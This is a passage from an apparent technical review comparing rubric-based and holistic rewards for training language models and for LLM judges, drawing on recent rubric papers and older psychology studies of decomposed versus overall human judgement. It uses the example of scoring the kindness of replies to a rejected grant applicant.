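Here cⱼ is 1 if answer y meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand, using 1.0 for Essential criteria, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. An answer meets a Pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake it describes.

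An invented rubric for the grant applicant might look like this:

| Category | Weight | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | Takes the lost eight months seriously |
| Important | 0.7 | Offers to go through the reviewers' comments |
| Important | 0.7 | Leaves it to her when to start again |
| Optional | 0.3 | Has fewer than 150 words |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | Avoids blaming her for the rejection |

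The weights add up to 3.6. A reply that misses only the Essential item, weighted 1.0, scores 2.6/3.6, or about 0.72. A reply that takes her loss seriously but runs to 200 words and doesn't offer to go through the comments gets the same score, because the weights of the two items it misses, 0.7 and 0.3, also add up to 1.0. Training would favour neither reply, although most people would find the second much kinder.

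This conflicts with how Gunjal and colleagues tell the rubric writer to treat an Essential item, which is that a response without it is invalid. For a response missing the Essential item to always score below one that includes it, the Essential weight here would have to exceed 2.6, the total of all the other weights.

The same thing can happen with their own rubrics. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. The rubric has two Essential items, three Important ones, one Optional and one Pitfall, so the weights total 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose still scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

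### Five rewards compared

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with five different rewards. They used about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts, with gpt-4o-mini as the judge throughout.

| Reward | What the judge sees besides the prompt and answer | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct overall score** | Nothing | One score from 1 to 10 |
| **Reference-guided score** | The reference answer | One score from 1 to 10 |
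| **Generic list** | Four criteria, the same for every prompt | Yes or no for each, weighted equally |
| **Weighted sum** | Criteria written for the prompt | Yes or no for each, weighted by category |
| **Overall score with the rubric in view** | Criteria written for the prompt | One score from 1 to 10 |

Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Across the two benchmarks, the overall score given with the rubric in view did best. It beat the direct overall score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are relative, so 31% would raise a score of 20 to about 26. Its lead over reference-guided scoring was small but consistent. The weighted sum also improved on the untrained policy, but the researchers found it more brittle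 than letting the judge combine the criteria.

The generic list underperformed, which the paper attributes to its leaving out what each prompt requires, but the list also differs from the prompt-specific rubrics in other ways. Its four criteria are that the response is factually correct, answers every essential part of the question, is concise, and is "genuinely helpful" for the person's situation. The last is close to the whole concept being decomposed, and completeness and concision are evaluations as well. The prompt-specific medical criteria are mostly base properties, such as whether the answer recommends about 150 units. They also contain facts from the reference answer, which a judge using the generic list never sees. The result therefore doesn't establish that fixed lists do worse because they are the same for every prompt.

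### How much the reference answer contributes

A smaller experiment separates the rubric from the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. In all four cells of this table, the judge gave a single overall score during training:

| | No rubric | Rubric written for the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **No reference answer** | 23.9% | 32.0% |
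| **Reference answer used** | 31.7% | 35.9% |

In the bottom left cell, the judge compares each answer with the reference, while in the bottom right cell only the rubric writer sees the reference. A rubric adds 8.1 points when there is no reference answer and 4.2 when there is one. The facts in the reference therefore explain part of the benefit of the best design, but criteria help even without them. The model trained with rubrics written by physicians scored 34.8%, about the same as with the best synthetic rubrics. The model trained to imitate expert answers scored only 20.4%.

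The rubric writer doesn't have to be a strong model. With no reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9%. The lower score is about the same as the score from giving the judge the reference answer. Perhaps a judge that has to give a quick overall score overlooks requirements that even a small model can list when asked.

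Small gaps in these results mean little, since two apparently similar set-ups scored 35.9% and 37.2%. In a separate test with four judges, the gain from a rubric ranged from 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge to 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter one.

Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of the rubric. Keeping only the Essential items lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the less important criteria were useful. Removing the category labels did not lower the score (38.8%), and neither did removing the pitfalls (37.2%). Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because language models are poor at predicting the mistakes that matter. The wording may be another reason, since their instructions for medical rubrics have each pitfall begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". Unless someone rewords such an item before scoring, a judge that applies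 it literally will reward the mistake.

### HealthBench as a test

HealthBench is also scored with rubrics, using about 48,000 criteria that physicians wrote for its conversations and weighted by importance. A response's score is the points it earns divided by the points available, which is nearly the same formula as the weighted sum above. A policy trained to cover a list of points may do well on such a test even if a physician reading the whole answer wouldn't prefer it. Gunjal and colleagues also used gpt-4o-mini as the judge in both training and evaluation, so a policy that learned to score well with that judge would keep its advantage in the test.

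GPQA-Diamond has neither problem because each question has one correct option. The gain there was much smaller, but it suggests the policy learned more than how to satisfy checklists. Neither test measures anything like kindness, and a developer who wants kind replies will rarely have a reference answer to work from.

### Criteria without separate scores

The best reward in this experiment comes from a judge that reads the criteria but gives a single overall score instead of scoring each criterion separately. So the experiment supports writing criteria for each prompt, but is evidence against adding up separate verdicts with fixed weights.

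The judge may have done better than the sum for several reasons. A judge can treat a missing Essential item as fatal, whereas fixed weights don't let one item change how much the others count. It can give partial credit, which a yes-or-no verdict can't. It can also consider qualities that the rubric omits, although Gunjal and colleagues instruct it to rate how well the answer satisfies the criteria. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it tests only one set of weights, chosen by hand. Zhang and colleagues' gate, which learned its weights from people's overall choices, did much better than a plain average, so a learned rule might have narrowed the gap here.

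When a judge combines the criteria into one score, nobody can see how it weighed them, and different judges may weigh them differently. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) found that three judges agreed on only 7 of 16 places in a ranking of models when they gave overall scores with a checklist in view, but on all 16 when the scores came from filtered yes-or-no criteria. This result is about evaluating models rather than training them, and judges can agree on a wrong ranking.

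### Criteria from contrasting answers

A language model that sees only a prompt tends to write criteria that any decent answer would meet. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues instead show the model two answers and tell it which one people or a scoring system preferred. The model then writes criteria that explain the difference. One prompt asks for the negative of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." The resulting rubric requires a negative sentence that keeps the original meaning and structure.

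Liu and colleagues sort the criteria into "hard rules", which are explicit in the prompt, and "principles", which describe implicit qualities. This is close to the division between base properties and evaluative sub-concepts. If the prompt is to write a vivid character sketch in fewer than two paragraphs, the paragraph limit is a hard rule and "use original expressions" is a principle. But "use strong imagery" also counts as a hard rule because it is a requirement in the prompt, even though people could easily disagree about whether an answer's imagery is strong.

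Liu and colleagues remove bad rubrics by having the same language model judge each pair of answers again with the rubric in view. They keep the rubric only if the model picks the preferred answer. They use the remaining rubrics to train two models. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses that rubric to pick the better of two answers. As in the best design of Gunjal and colleagues, the criteria don't get separate scores.

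Liu and colleagues then used these verdicts to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a required format, the policy scored 79.5, compared with 76.0 for policies trained with either ArmoRM or Skywork, a reward model that gives one overall score. The advantage was smaller on two benchmarks of general chat, where the new policy averaged 48.6 and the Skywork policy 47.9. On HealthBench, the new policy scored 23.8, compared with 22.5 for the ArmoRM policy and 21.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before this training.

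The largest gain is on explicit requirements, where hard rules should help most. These comparisons don't show that the rubrics caused the gain, because the competing reward models were also trained on different data. A judge trained on the same pairs without rubrics would be a better control.

### Splitting criteria further

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that a criterion most answers meet does little to separate them. In their method, recursive rubric decomposition, a language model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, then writes criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones. For example, it might split "shows empathy" into "mentions the eight months" and "doesn't hurry her towards the next application".

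After each round, the method discards criteria that overlap with others or favour a weak model's answer over a strong model's. It stops after rejecting 15 proposals. On one set of test questions, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on how often such a rubric will pick the worse of two answers. Suppose there are m equally weighted criteria. Each favours the better answer by an average margin μ, with random error of variance σ², and the errors of any two criteria have correlation ρ. The probability of a wrong verdict is then at most

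exp( −(μ²/2σ²) · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

A list of m criteria whose errors have correlation ρ counts as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent criteria. If the errors are uncorrelated, 20 criteria count as 20. If ρ is 0.3, seven criteria count as 2.5, 20 count as 3.0, and no list, however long, counts as more than about 3.3. Splitting kindness into warmth, respect and consideration may gain little if a judge who is wrong about one tends to be wrong about the others.

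Shen and colleagues give correlated criteria less weight to limit double counting. The weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and 1 is a vector of ones. For example, if two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is independent of both, the first two get weights of about 0.75 each and the third gets 1. This method requires no preference labels, but it assumes that no single criterion dominates, which is doubtful for a rubric with an Essential item.

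They trained two policies on 4,000 prompts from real conversations and tested them on BiGGen Bench, which covers abilities such as reasoning, planning and safety:

| Reward used in training | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 77.9 | 67.0 |
| One overall judgement | 78.5 | 66.3 |
| Ordinary prompt-specific rubric | 79.2 | 66.9 |
| Recursive rubric, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 |
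| Recursive rubric, weights from a language model | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Recursive rubric, adjusted for correlation | 82.8 | 71.1 |

An ordinary rubric was barely better than one overall judgement, while the full method was better by 4.3 and 4.8 points. So the quality of the criteria mattered more than having criteria at all. Weights set by a language model did slightly worse than equal weights, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that category labels added nothing.

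Training with ordinary rubrics also lowered Llama's safety score from 70.1 to 61.0, a drop that the overall scores don't show. The safety score was 70.8 after training with an overall judgement and 70.9 with the full method. One plausible explanation is that criteria written for an everyday request seldom mention safety, whereas a judge giving an overall verdict can still consider it.

These results favour a weighted sum over an overall judgement, but Shen and colleagues' overall judge didn't see a rubric. They therefore didn't test the design that won in Gunjal and colleagues' earlier experiment, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Like HealthBench, BiGGen Bench scores answers against criteria written for each prompt. The filter based on the assumption that the stronger model's reply is better is a poor fit for kindness, since a more capable model doesn't always write the kinder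 reply. Shen and colleagues recommend turning it off where people may prefer caution or brevity.

### Criteria for a single comparison

*Open Rubric System* writes new criteria for each pair of answers rather than for each prompt. A fixed text, the "meta-rubric", sets out general principles for choosing criteria and lists the failures that no answer may have. The judge lists the differences between the two answers, writes weighted criteria for those differences, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. A separate program averages the scores.

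For the two grant replies, suppose the quiet reply scores 2 points higher than the brisk one on "takes the lost work seriously", which has a weight of 3, and 1 point lower on "gives usable next steps", which has a weight of 2. The quiet reply's score is then (3·2 − 2·1)/5 = 0.8. During training, the system compares each of the policy's answers with a random answer from the same group, and adds or subtracts reward for requirements a program can check, such as a word limit.

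*Open Rubric System* compares training runs that used the same policy and prompts and differed only in the reward. One version of the rubric system scored answers one at a time, and the full version scored them in pairs.

| Test | Undivided reward model | Rubric, single answers | Rubric, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
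| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese Simple QA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| **Average** | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Most of the improvement in the average comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. On the other four tests, the full system beats the reward model that gives one overall score by only about 1 point on average. The full system also uses a general-purpose judge with 235 billion parameters instead of a trained reward model, so some of the gain may come from the judge. A test in which the same judge picked the better answer in each pair without any criteria would have shown how much the criteria added.

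This kind of reward takes a lot of compute. The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of the time in each training step, longer than generating the answers.

Of the five benchmarks, EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding, comes closest to measuring kindness. It is also the only one on which the reward model that gives one overall score produced the best result. The difference was one point, too small to support a conclusion from one training run per reward. Apart from JudgeMark-v2, the rubrics produced the largest gains on IFScale, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

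## Do people and AI judges score more accurately part by part or all at once?

Training experiments test a whole pipeline, so a policy can improve or get worse for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the scores. Measuring accuracy directly requires a correct answer to compare the scores with. A job applicant's score might be compared with how well the person later does the job, but a score for how kind a reply is can usually be compared only with other people's opinions. Psychologists have compared overall judgements with combined part scores since at least the 1940s, mostly in cases with a measurable outcome.

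### Experts and formulas

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a typical case from the University of Oregon. The psychology faculty rated 111 of their graduate students on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes compared three ways of predicting those ratings at admission, using correlation, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no linear relationship.

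| Prediction | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's overall rating | 0.19 |
| Formula with weights fitted to data | 0.38 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.48 |

Both formulas used only an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college. The committee's figure is uncertain because it covers only 23 students.

Equal weights can beat fitted ones because fitted weights are unstable in small samples. According to Dawes, fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they do better than equal weights on new cases. If kindness were split into ten parts, that would be 150 to 200 labelled replies, far fewer than most preference datasets contain.

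Dawes's explanation is that people are good at deciding what to look for and scoring it, but bad at combining the scores. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had coded predicted survival.

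Inconsistency is part of the problem. A formula fitted to an expert's past judgements usually predicts outcomes better than the expert does, because it applies the same weights every time. Such formulas did better than 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at telling neurosis from psychosis using personality tests. In an apparent exception, 43 loan officers correctly classified 74% of firms as solvent or heading for bankruptcy, while formulas fitted to their judgements managed 72%. But when another researcher rescaled the skewed financial ratios, most of the formulas beat the officers.

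*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. In each study, a formula and a human judge predicted the same outcome, and the judge had roughly the same information as the formula, or more.

| Outcome | Formula | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
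| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic measures, such as completing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's advantage is large for job performance and negligible in the last row. It also disappears for two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for fitting the weights to the same data used to test them. In one sample of 38 students, the faculty did much better than the formula (a correlation of 0.74 versus 0.54). Still, the average results consistently favour formulas, and Kuncel and colleagues cite earlier research finding that experts rarely add useful insight when they depart from a fixed rule.

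These studies compare ways of combining information, much of which consists of existing test scores and grades. A labeller who scores a reply for warmth and respect has to produce those scores first. But some of the outcomes being predicted were themselves overall impressions, including the faculty ratings at Oregon and the supervisors' ratings often used to measure job performance. So a formula can predict other people's overall evaluations better than an expert can, at least when those people have had months or years to form them.

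Dawes also gives an example in which the parts are clearly base properties and the outcome is an evaluation. Twenty-seven people in Oregon recorded how often they made love with their partner and how often they argued. The rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments had a correlation of 0.40 with how happy they said they were together, although neither rate predicted happiness significantly by itself. A study of 28 couples in Texas found a correlation of 0.81. Dawes suggests that the Texas figure was higher because people rated their happiness after keeping the records, and one participant decided to divorce after seeing the numbers. Labellers who score the parts of kindness first might similarly revise their overall verdict to match those scores.

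### Agreement between raters

When there is no outcome to check ratings against, researchers often measure whether raters agree. The US National Institutes of Health once refused to have reviewers rate grant proposals on separate criteria, because nobody had compared this with overall ratings on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) made that comparison at scientific conventions. Some participants gave each talk one overall rating, while others rated it on five criteria.

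The separate ratings agreed better in four of the six sessions, significantly so in three. The difference was also significant across all sessions combined. In a second experiment with posters, separate ratings again agreed better, but not significantly. This is good evidence about reliability, but reliability is different from accuracy. Combining five ratings also cancels some of the random error in each, so the improvement may come partly from asking more questions.

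A study of 115 employees shows that scoring part by part can increase agreement without increasing accuracy. The employees rated their own jobs on 13 scales on two occasions, according to the abstract reprinted in Alpha Architect's *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* (2013). Combining part ratings with a formula improved agreement between employees, but overall judgements were just as stable over time and matched the ratings of job analysts and supervisors just as well.

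Ratings can also be checked against paired choices, which are closer to preference data. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) had people rate colleges described by four characteristics, both overall and on each characteristic, and also compare the colleges in pairs. With 10 colleges, the sum of a person's separate ratings matched their paired choices better than their overall ratings did, but this was not the case with 60 colleges.

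The participants still preferred giving overall ratings, as they did in a third experiment on job applicants. Arkes and colleagues considered whether people prefer overall ratings because they make it easier to count appealing considerations that should be left out. That would be a reason to require separate ratings in hiring, but it is less clearly a fault when rating kindness, because a labeller might count something important that the list omitted.

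Teachers face the same choice when they mark essays. They can give marks for each criterion in a rubric, or use comparative judgement, in which markers decide which of two whole essays is better and a model such as Bradley-Terry turns the choices into a scale. Royce Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, examines the common university practice of announcing the criteria in advance. In notes for a keynote talk, Sadler argues that this kind of grading dominates education despite weak theoretical backing, and often produces unsound judgements. He describes an alternative in which markers judge the whole first and then explain their judgement. *OpenRubrics* follows roughly that order, since it writes criteria to explain an existing preference. Sadler's objection is theoretical, though, so developers can't use it to estimate how much preset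 criteria reduce accuracy.

### Splitting the answer or splitting the standard

Experiments with AI judges can control more than experiments with people, because the same model can score the same item under different instructions. Xinran Zhang (2026) did this for a factual task in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labels the candidate as fully, partially or not supported by the reference. A candidate that is correct but leaves out something in the reference counts as partially supported.

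There were four sets of instructions:

- **Split answer.** The judge lists the claims in the candidate and checks each one against the reference.
- **Whole answer.** The judge considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, but doesn't list claims.
- **Split reference.** The judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the candidate covers each one.
- **Split both.** The judge makes both lists.

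Each design used a single call to the model, with the same inputs and about the same amount of instruction. Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and built two candidates for each question. One was always an exact copy of the reference. For TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, the other candidate was usually such a misconception. For ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and need several answers, the other candidate covered only the first half of those answers. This table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the resulting labels:

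| Dataset | Judge | Split answer | Whole answer | Split reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ASQA** | Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | not run | not run |
| **TruthfulQA** | Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
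| | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 94.5 | not run | not run |

On ASQA, splitting the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than judging it whole, while splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate. One ASQA question shows why. The reference gives the dates when the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution was passed and ratified, but the incomplete answer gives only the ratification date, December 6, 1865. A judge that splits the answer finds one claim and confirms it, with nothing to show that a date is missing. If the judge splits the reference instead, it has two claims to check and sees that the answer covers only one.

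Every design could recognise an exact copy, so the designs differed more on the incomplete answers than in the totals. On the incomplete answers, GPT-4.1 was right 16% of the time when it split the answer and 87% when it split the reference. The instructions for splitting the answer didn't mention completeness, but a version that asked for it still did worse than whole-answer judging in a smaller test. Splitting both the answer and the reference used the most tokens, and its accuracy fell between that of the two one-sided designs.

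On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers contradict the reference instead of omitting part of it, splitting the answer was at least as accurate as judging it whole, and significantly more accurate for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. Checking claims one by one may help a judge notice a contradiction. The third dataset, QAMPARI, has questions with long lists of answers, and the incomplete candidates again gave only half of the list. All four judges were 1.75 to 7 points less accurate there when they split the answer.

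The ranking also depends on what the label means. Zhang labelled 60 of the items and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all of them incomplete ASQA answers. The original labels called these answers partially supported, but Zhang considered them correct, if not exhaustive, and labelled them supported. Under these looser labels, splitting the answer beat whole-answer judging for all three judges that ran every design, and splitting the reference came last. With GPT-4.1, splitting the answer scored 54 out of 60, whole-answer judging 53 and splitting the reference 51, whereas under the original labels they scored 49, 50 and 56. A gap of one or two items, labelled by one person, can't establish which design is better, but the change in scores shows that a judge good at spotting omissions loses points when omissions no longer count as faults.

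Splitting the reference was also too strict on answers that language models wrote freely, marking only 16% to 38% of the full answers as supported. However, the "full" labels are noisy because nobody checked that those answers were complete.

All of these labels concern factual support, not whether an answer is good, clear or considerate, and the claims on the judge's lists are close to base properties. Only the point about omissions carries over to kindness. A labeller who checks the brisk reply to the grant applicant sentence by sentence may find an apology, a true statistic and ten usable tips, with nothing wrong in any of them. To notice that the reply never mentions her eight months of work, the labeller needs a list of what a kind reply would do here. A rubric for the prompt is such a list, but there is no reference answer to settle what belongs on it. A list that required next steps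 would fail some kind replies, just as splitting the reference failed many of the freely written answers.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

A developer with a rubric must decide whether to show the judge one criterion per request or all of them together. Developers often separate the requests to avoid the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the ratings of separate attributes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judges in both modes. Each judge gave a verdict on every criterion in both modes, so neither mode tests scoring without separate criteria.

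The correct answers came from people. There were nine sets of items from seven benchmarks, including chemistry answers, essays by English learners, chatbot conversations and HelpSteer2. With three judges and nine sets, the study has 27 comparisons between the modes:

| Result of showing the whole rubric at once | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Accuracy about the same (within 5 points) | 16 |
| Inconclusive | 7 |
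| More accurate | 2 |
| Less accurate | 2 |

Both gains were on the learner essays, where Luna improved by 5.9 points and Gemini by 6.1. Luna lost 5.3 points on answers to everyday questions, and Gemini lost 4.5 on HelpSteer2. Only the essay gains clearly remain significant after correcting for 27 comparisons. Even there, Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. The whole-rubric runs took place eight days later, so an unannounced change to a model could have affected the results. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites other research in which separate calls for each criterion tended to help with essay scoring and following instructions, so the question isn't settled. Separate requests cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much in this study.

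Whether AI judges score part by part or all at once matters less than an error they share. In both modes, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets with graded ratings. On HelpSteer2, the three judges matched the human rating on 39% to 55% of items when they saw one criterion at a time, while a fixed guess that ignored the reply matched 60%. Pooling the judges' verdicts never did significantly better than the most accurate single judge. Clarifying the rubric may not help either, since *Agreement Without Alignment* found that it made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people.

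AI judges also do better on some parts than on others. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had AI judges and experts compare 100 pairs of research plans. The judges agreed with the expert majority 78% to 84% of the time on which plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on which plan did better on clear execution, an evaluative sub-concept. The judges were also much stricter than the experts about individual rubric items. When experts said a plan met an item, the judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time.

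The number of possible grades also affects agreement. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement between AI judges and people was about 20 points higher when each criterion had two possible verdicts than when it had three, and concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity. Some of the gap must come from chance, though, because two people guessing at random among equally likely options agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three.

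### Combining overall and structured scores

A judge can also score an answer both part by part and all at once, as in DualJudge, a method from *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026). DualJudge weights the criteria using Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process. The judge compares the criteria in pairs and rates how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. A formula turns these ratings into weights.

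Suppose a judge says that warmth is three times as important as respect, and respect twice as important as usefulness. Warmth should then be six times as important as usefulness, and the weights come to 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If the judge instead says that warmth is only twice as important as usefulness, the comparisons conflict. A number called the consistency ratio (CR) measures the conflict. It is 0 in the consistent case and about 0.12 in the conflicting one. DualJudge then combines the two scores:

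final score = α · structured score + (1 − α) · overall score, where α = exp(−7 · CR)

With no conflict, α is 1 and the overall score has no influence. With a CR of 0.12, the structured score gets a little over 40% of the weight. The rule assumes that consistent comparisons are also accurate, but a judge could consistently overrate warmth.

He and colleagues tested this on 620 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark of questions in mathematics, reasoning, coding and academic subjects. These are the results when judges scored answers from 1 to 10:

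| Judge | Overall score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4% | 87.2% |

Judges that were worse at giving overall scores gained more from combining them with structured scores. Structured scoring alone sometimes made results worse. For Qwen3.5-9B, structured scoring alone reached only 81.4% with ordinary weights, although a variant that also modelled the judge's uncertainty reached 83.6%. He and colleagues suggest that strong models may already weigh several criteria internally. The gains may also arise because the combined method gives the judge a second attempt at each pair. Averaging two overall scores would have been a useful control for this.

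JudgeBench questions have right answers, so a judge can do better on the benchmark by checking the reasoning more carefully for errors. A judge comparing two replies to the grant applicant has no such errors to find. If it overlooks condescension when scoring the whole reply, scoring respect separately may help it notice, but only if it can recognise condescension when asked.

### Labelling kindness without an outcome

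Dawes considers a case much like scoring kindness, in which an admissions committee wants to predict "professional self-actualization", a quality nobody can define precisely or measure. He suggests the committee can still add up scores for things it believes contribute to it. This works if a higher score on each part counts in the applicant's favour whatever the other scores are, which is the isotonic condition that Kitch and Shah use. In kindness, warmth and respect probably meet this condition, at least roughly, but frankness doesn't.

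That condition may also help explain why a simple formula beat human experts in the selection studies but lost to an overall AI judgement in the training experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. A good exam score can reasonably make up for mediocre grades, but an answer that recommends a dangerous dose can't make up for it with other strengths. If kindness has requirements like that, such as not blaming the applicant for her rejection, a developer should let a failure on any of them override the sum.

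For parts that meet the condition, the human research gives developers a good reason to collect separate scores and combine them with a formula, but they would still need to check the result against overall judgements. They could divide labellers into three groups. Group A scores the parts, group B chooses the kinder of two replies, and group C makes the same choice, which is treated as the correct answer. The groups are separate because scoring the parts could influence people's overall choices, as may have happened in Texas. If a formula based on group A's scores predicts group C's choices better than group B's choices do, splitting has removed more noise than information. If group B's choices are the better predictor, people are probably responding to something missing from the list of parts. However, group B has an advantage because it does the same task as group C and may share its bad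 habits, such as favouring longer replies.

This test can't detect a mistake that all three groups make. Asking the grant applicant a month later whether the reply had been kind would give a measure closer to the outcomes in the selection studies. Her answer would help show whether the reply had comforted her or been useful. But people can remember flattery as kindness, so a developer who treated her answer as the correct one would be measuring how much she liked the reply, which is only part of what "kind" means.

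## Do the parts stay separate in the ratings and inside the model?

A formula that adds up scores for warmth and respect can improve on a labeller's overall verdict only if the two scores contain different information. If labellers decide how much they like a reply and then give it similar marks for everything, the formula counts one verdict several times. The weights then have little effect, because a developer could move weight from respect to warmth without changing which replies score higher. The same problem can arise in a reward model with a separate output for each part if it computes all of them from nearly the same internal signal.

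### Correlated ratings and the halo effect

Because of the halo effect, a labeller who has decided that the quiet reply to the grant applicant is kind may rate it highly for respect without checking how it treats the applicant's decisions. The labeller's ratings of warmth and respect would then be correlated even if the two qualities were unrelated.

The HelpSteer datasets show how strong such correlations can be. Wang and colleagues report how closely the ratings of each attribute followed the ratings of helpfulness:

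| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so helpfulness accounts for about 89% of the variation in correctness. The other 11% consists of noise and any variation specific to correctness.

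Wang and colleagues think the connection between helpfulness and correctness is real. Almost all the responses in HelpSteer2 are coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, so factual accuracy does more to separate the helpful ones from the rest. That is plausible, because a wrong answer seldom helps anyone. But the same annotators gave all five ratings, and a halo effect, in which liking or disliking a response pushes its ratings towards "good" or "bad", would produce the same pattern. The low figure for verbosity doesn't rule out a halo effect, because an annotator who likes a response has no particular reason to call it long.

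A rough calculation suggests that the two ratings share some errors. Annotators agreed at about 0.79 on each attribute. If helpfulness and correctness were the same thing, and separate groups of three people rated each, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.92, because each would contain its own noise. The actual correlation is slightly higher. This is only a hint, because the gap is small and the calculation treats the agreement statistic as a correlation.

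Ratings can also share errors without a halo effect, in which an annotator's overall impression of a response influences their ratings of its parts. An annotator who misses a false claim will overrate the response's correctness and then, reasonably, its helpfulness, because correctness is part of helpfulness.

Developers can check for a halo by having different people rate each attribute. If the correlation between attributes then falls by more than the extra noise explains, some of it came from having the same person rate both. A better test is to change one attribute and keep the others the same. For example, a developer could put a wrong success rate for grant applications into the quiet reply. Its accuracy ratings should fall, but if its warmth ratings fall too, raters are probably marking the whole reply down for the error.

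### Morality, grammar and price

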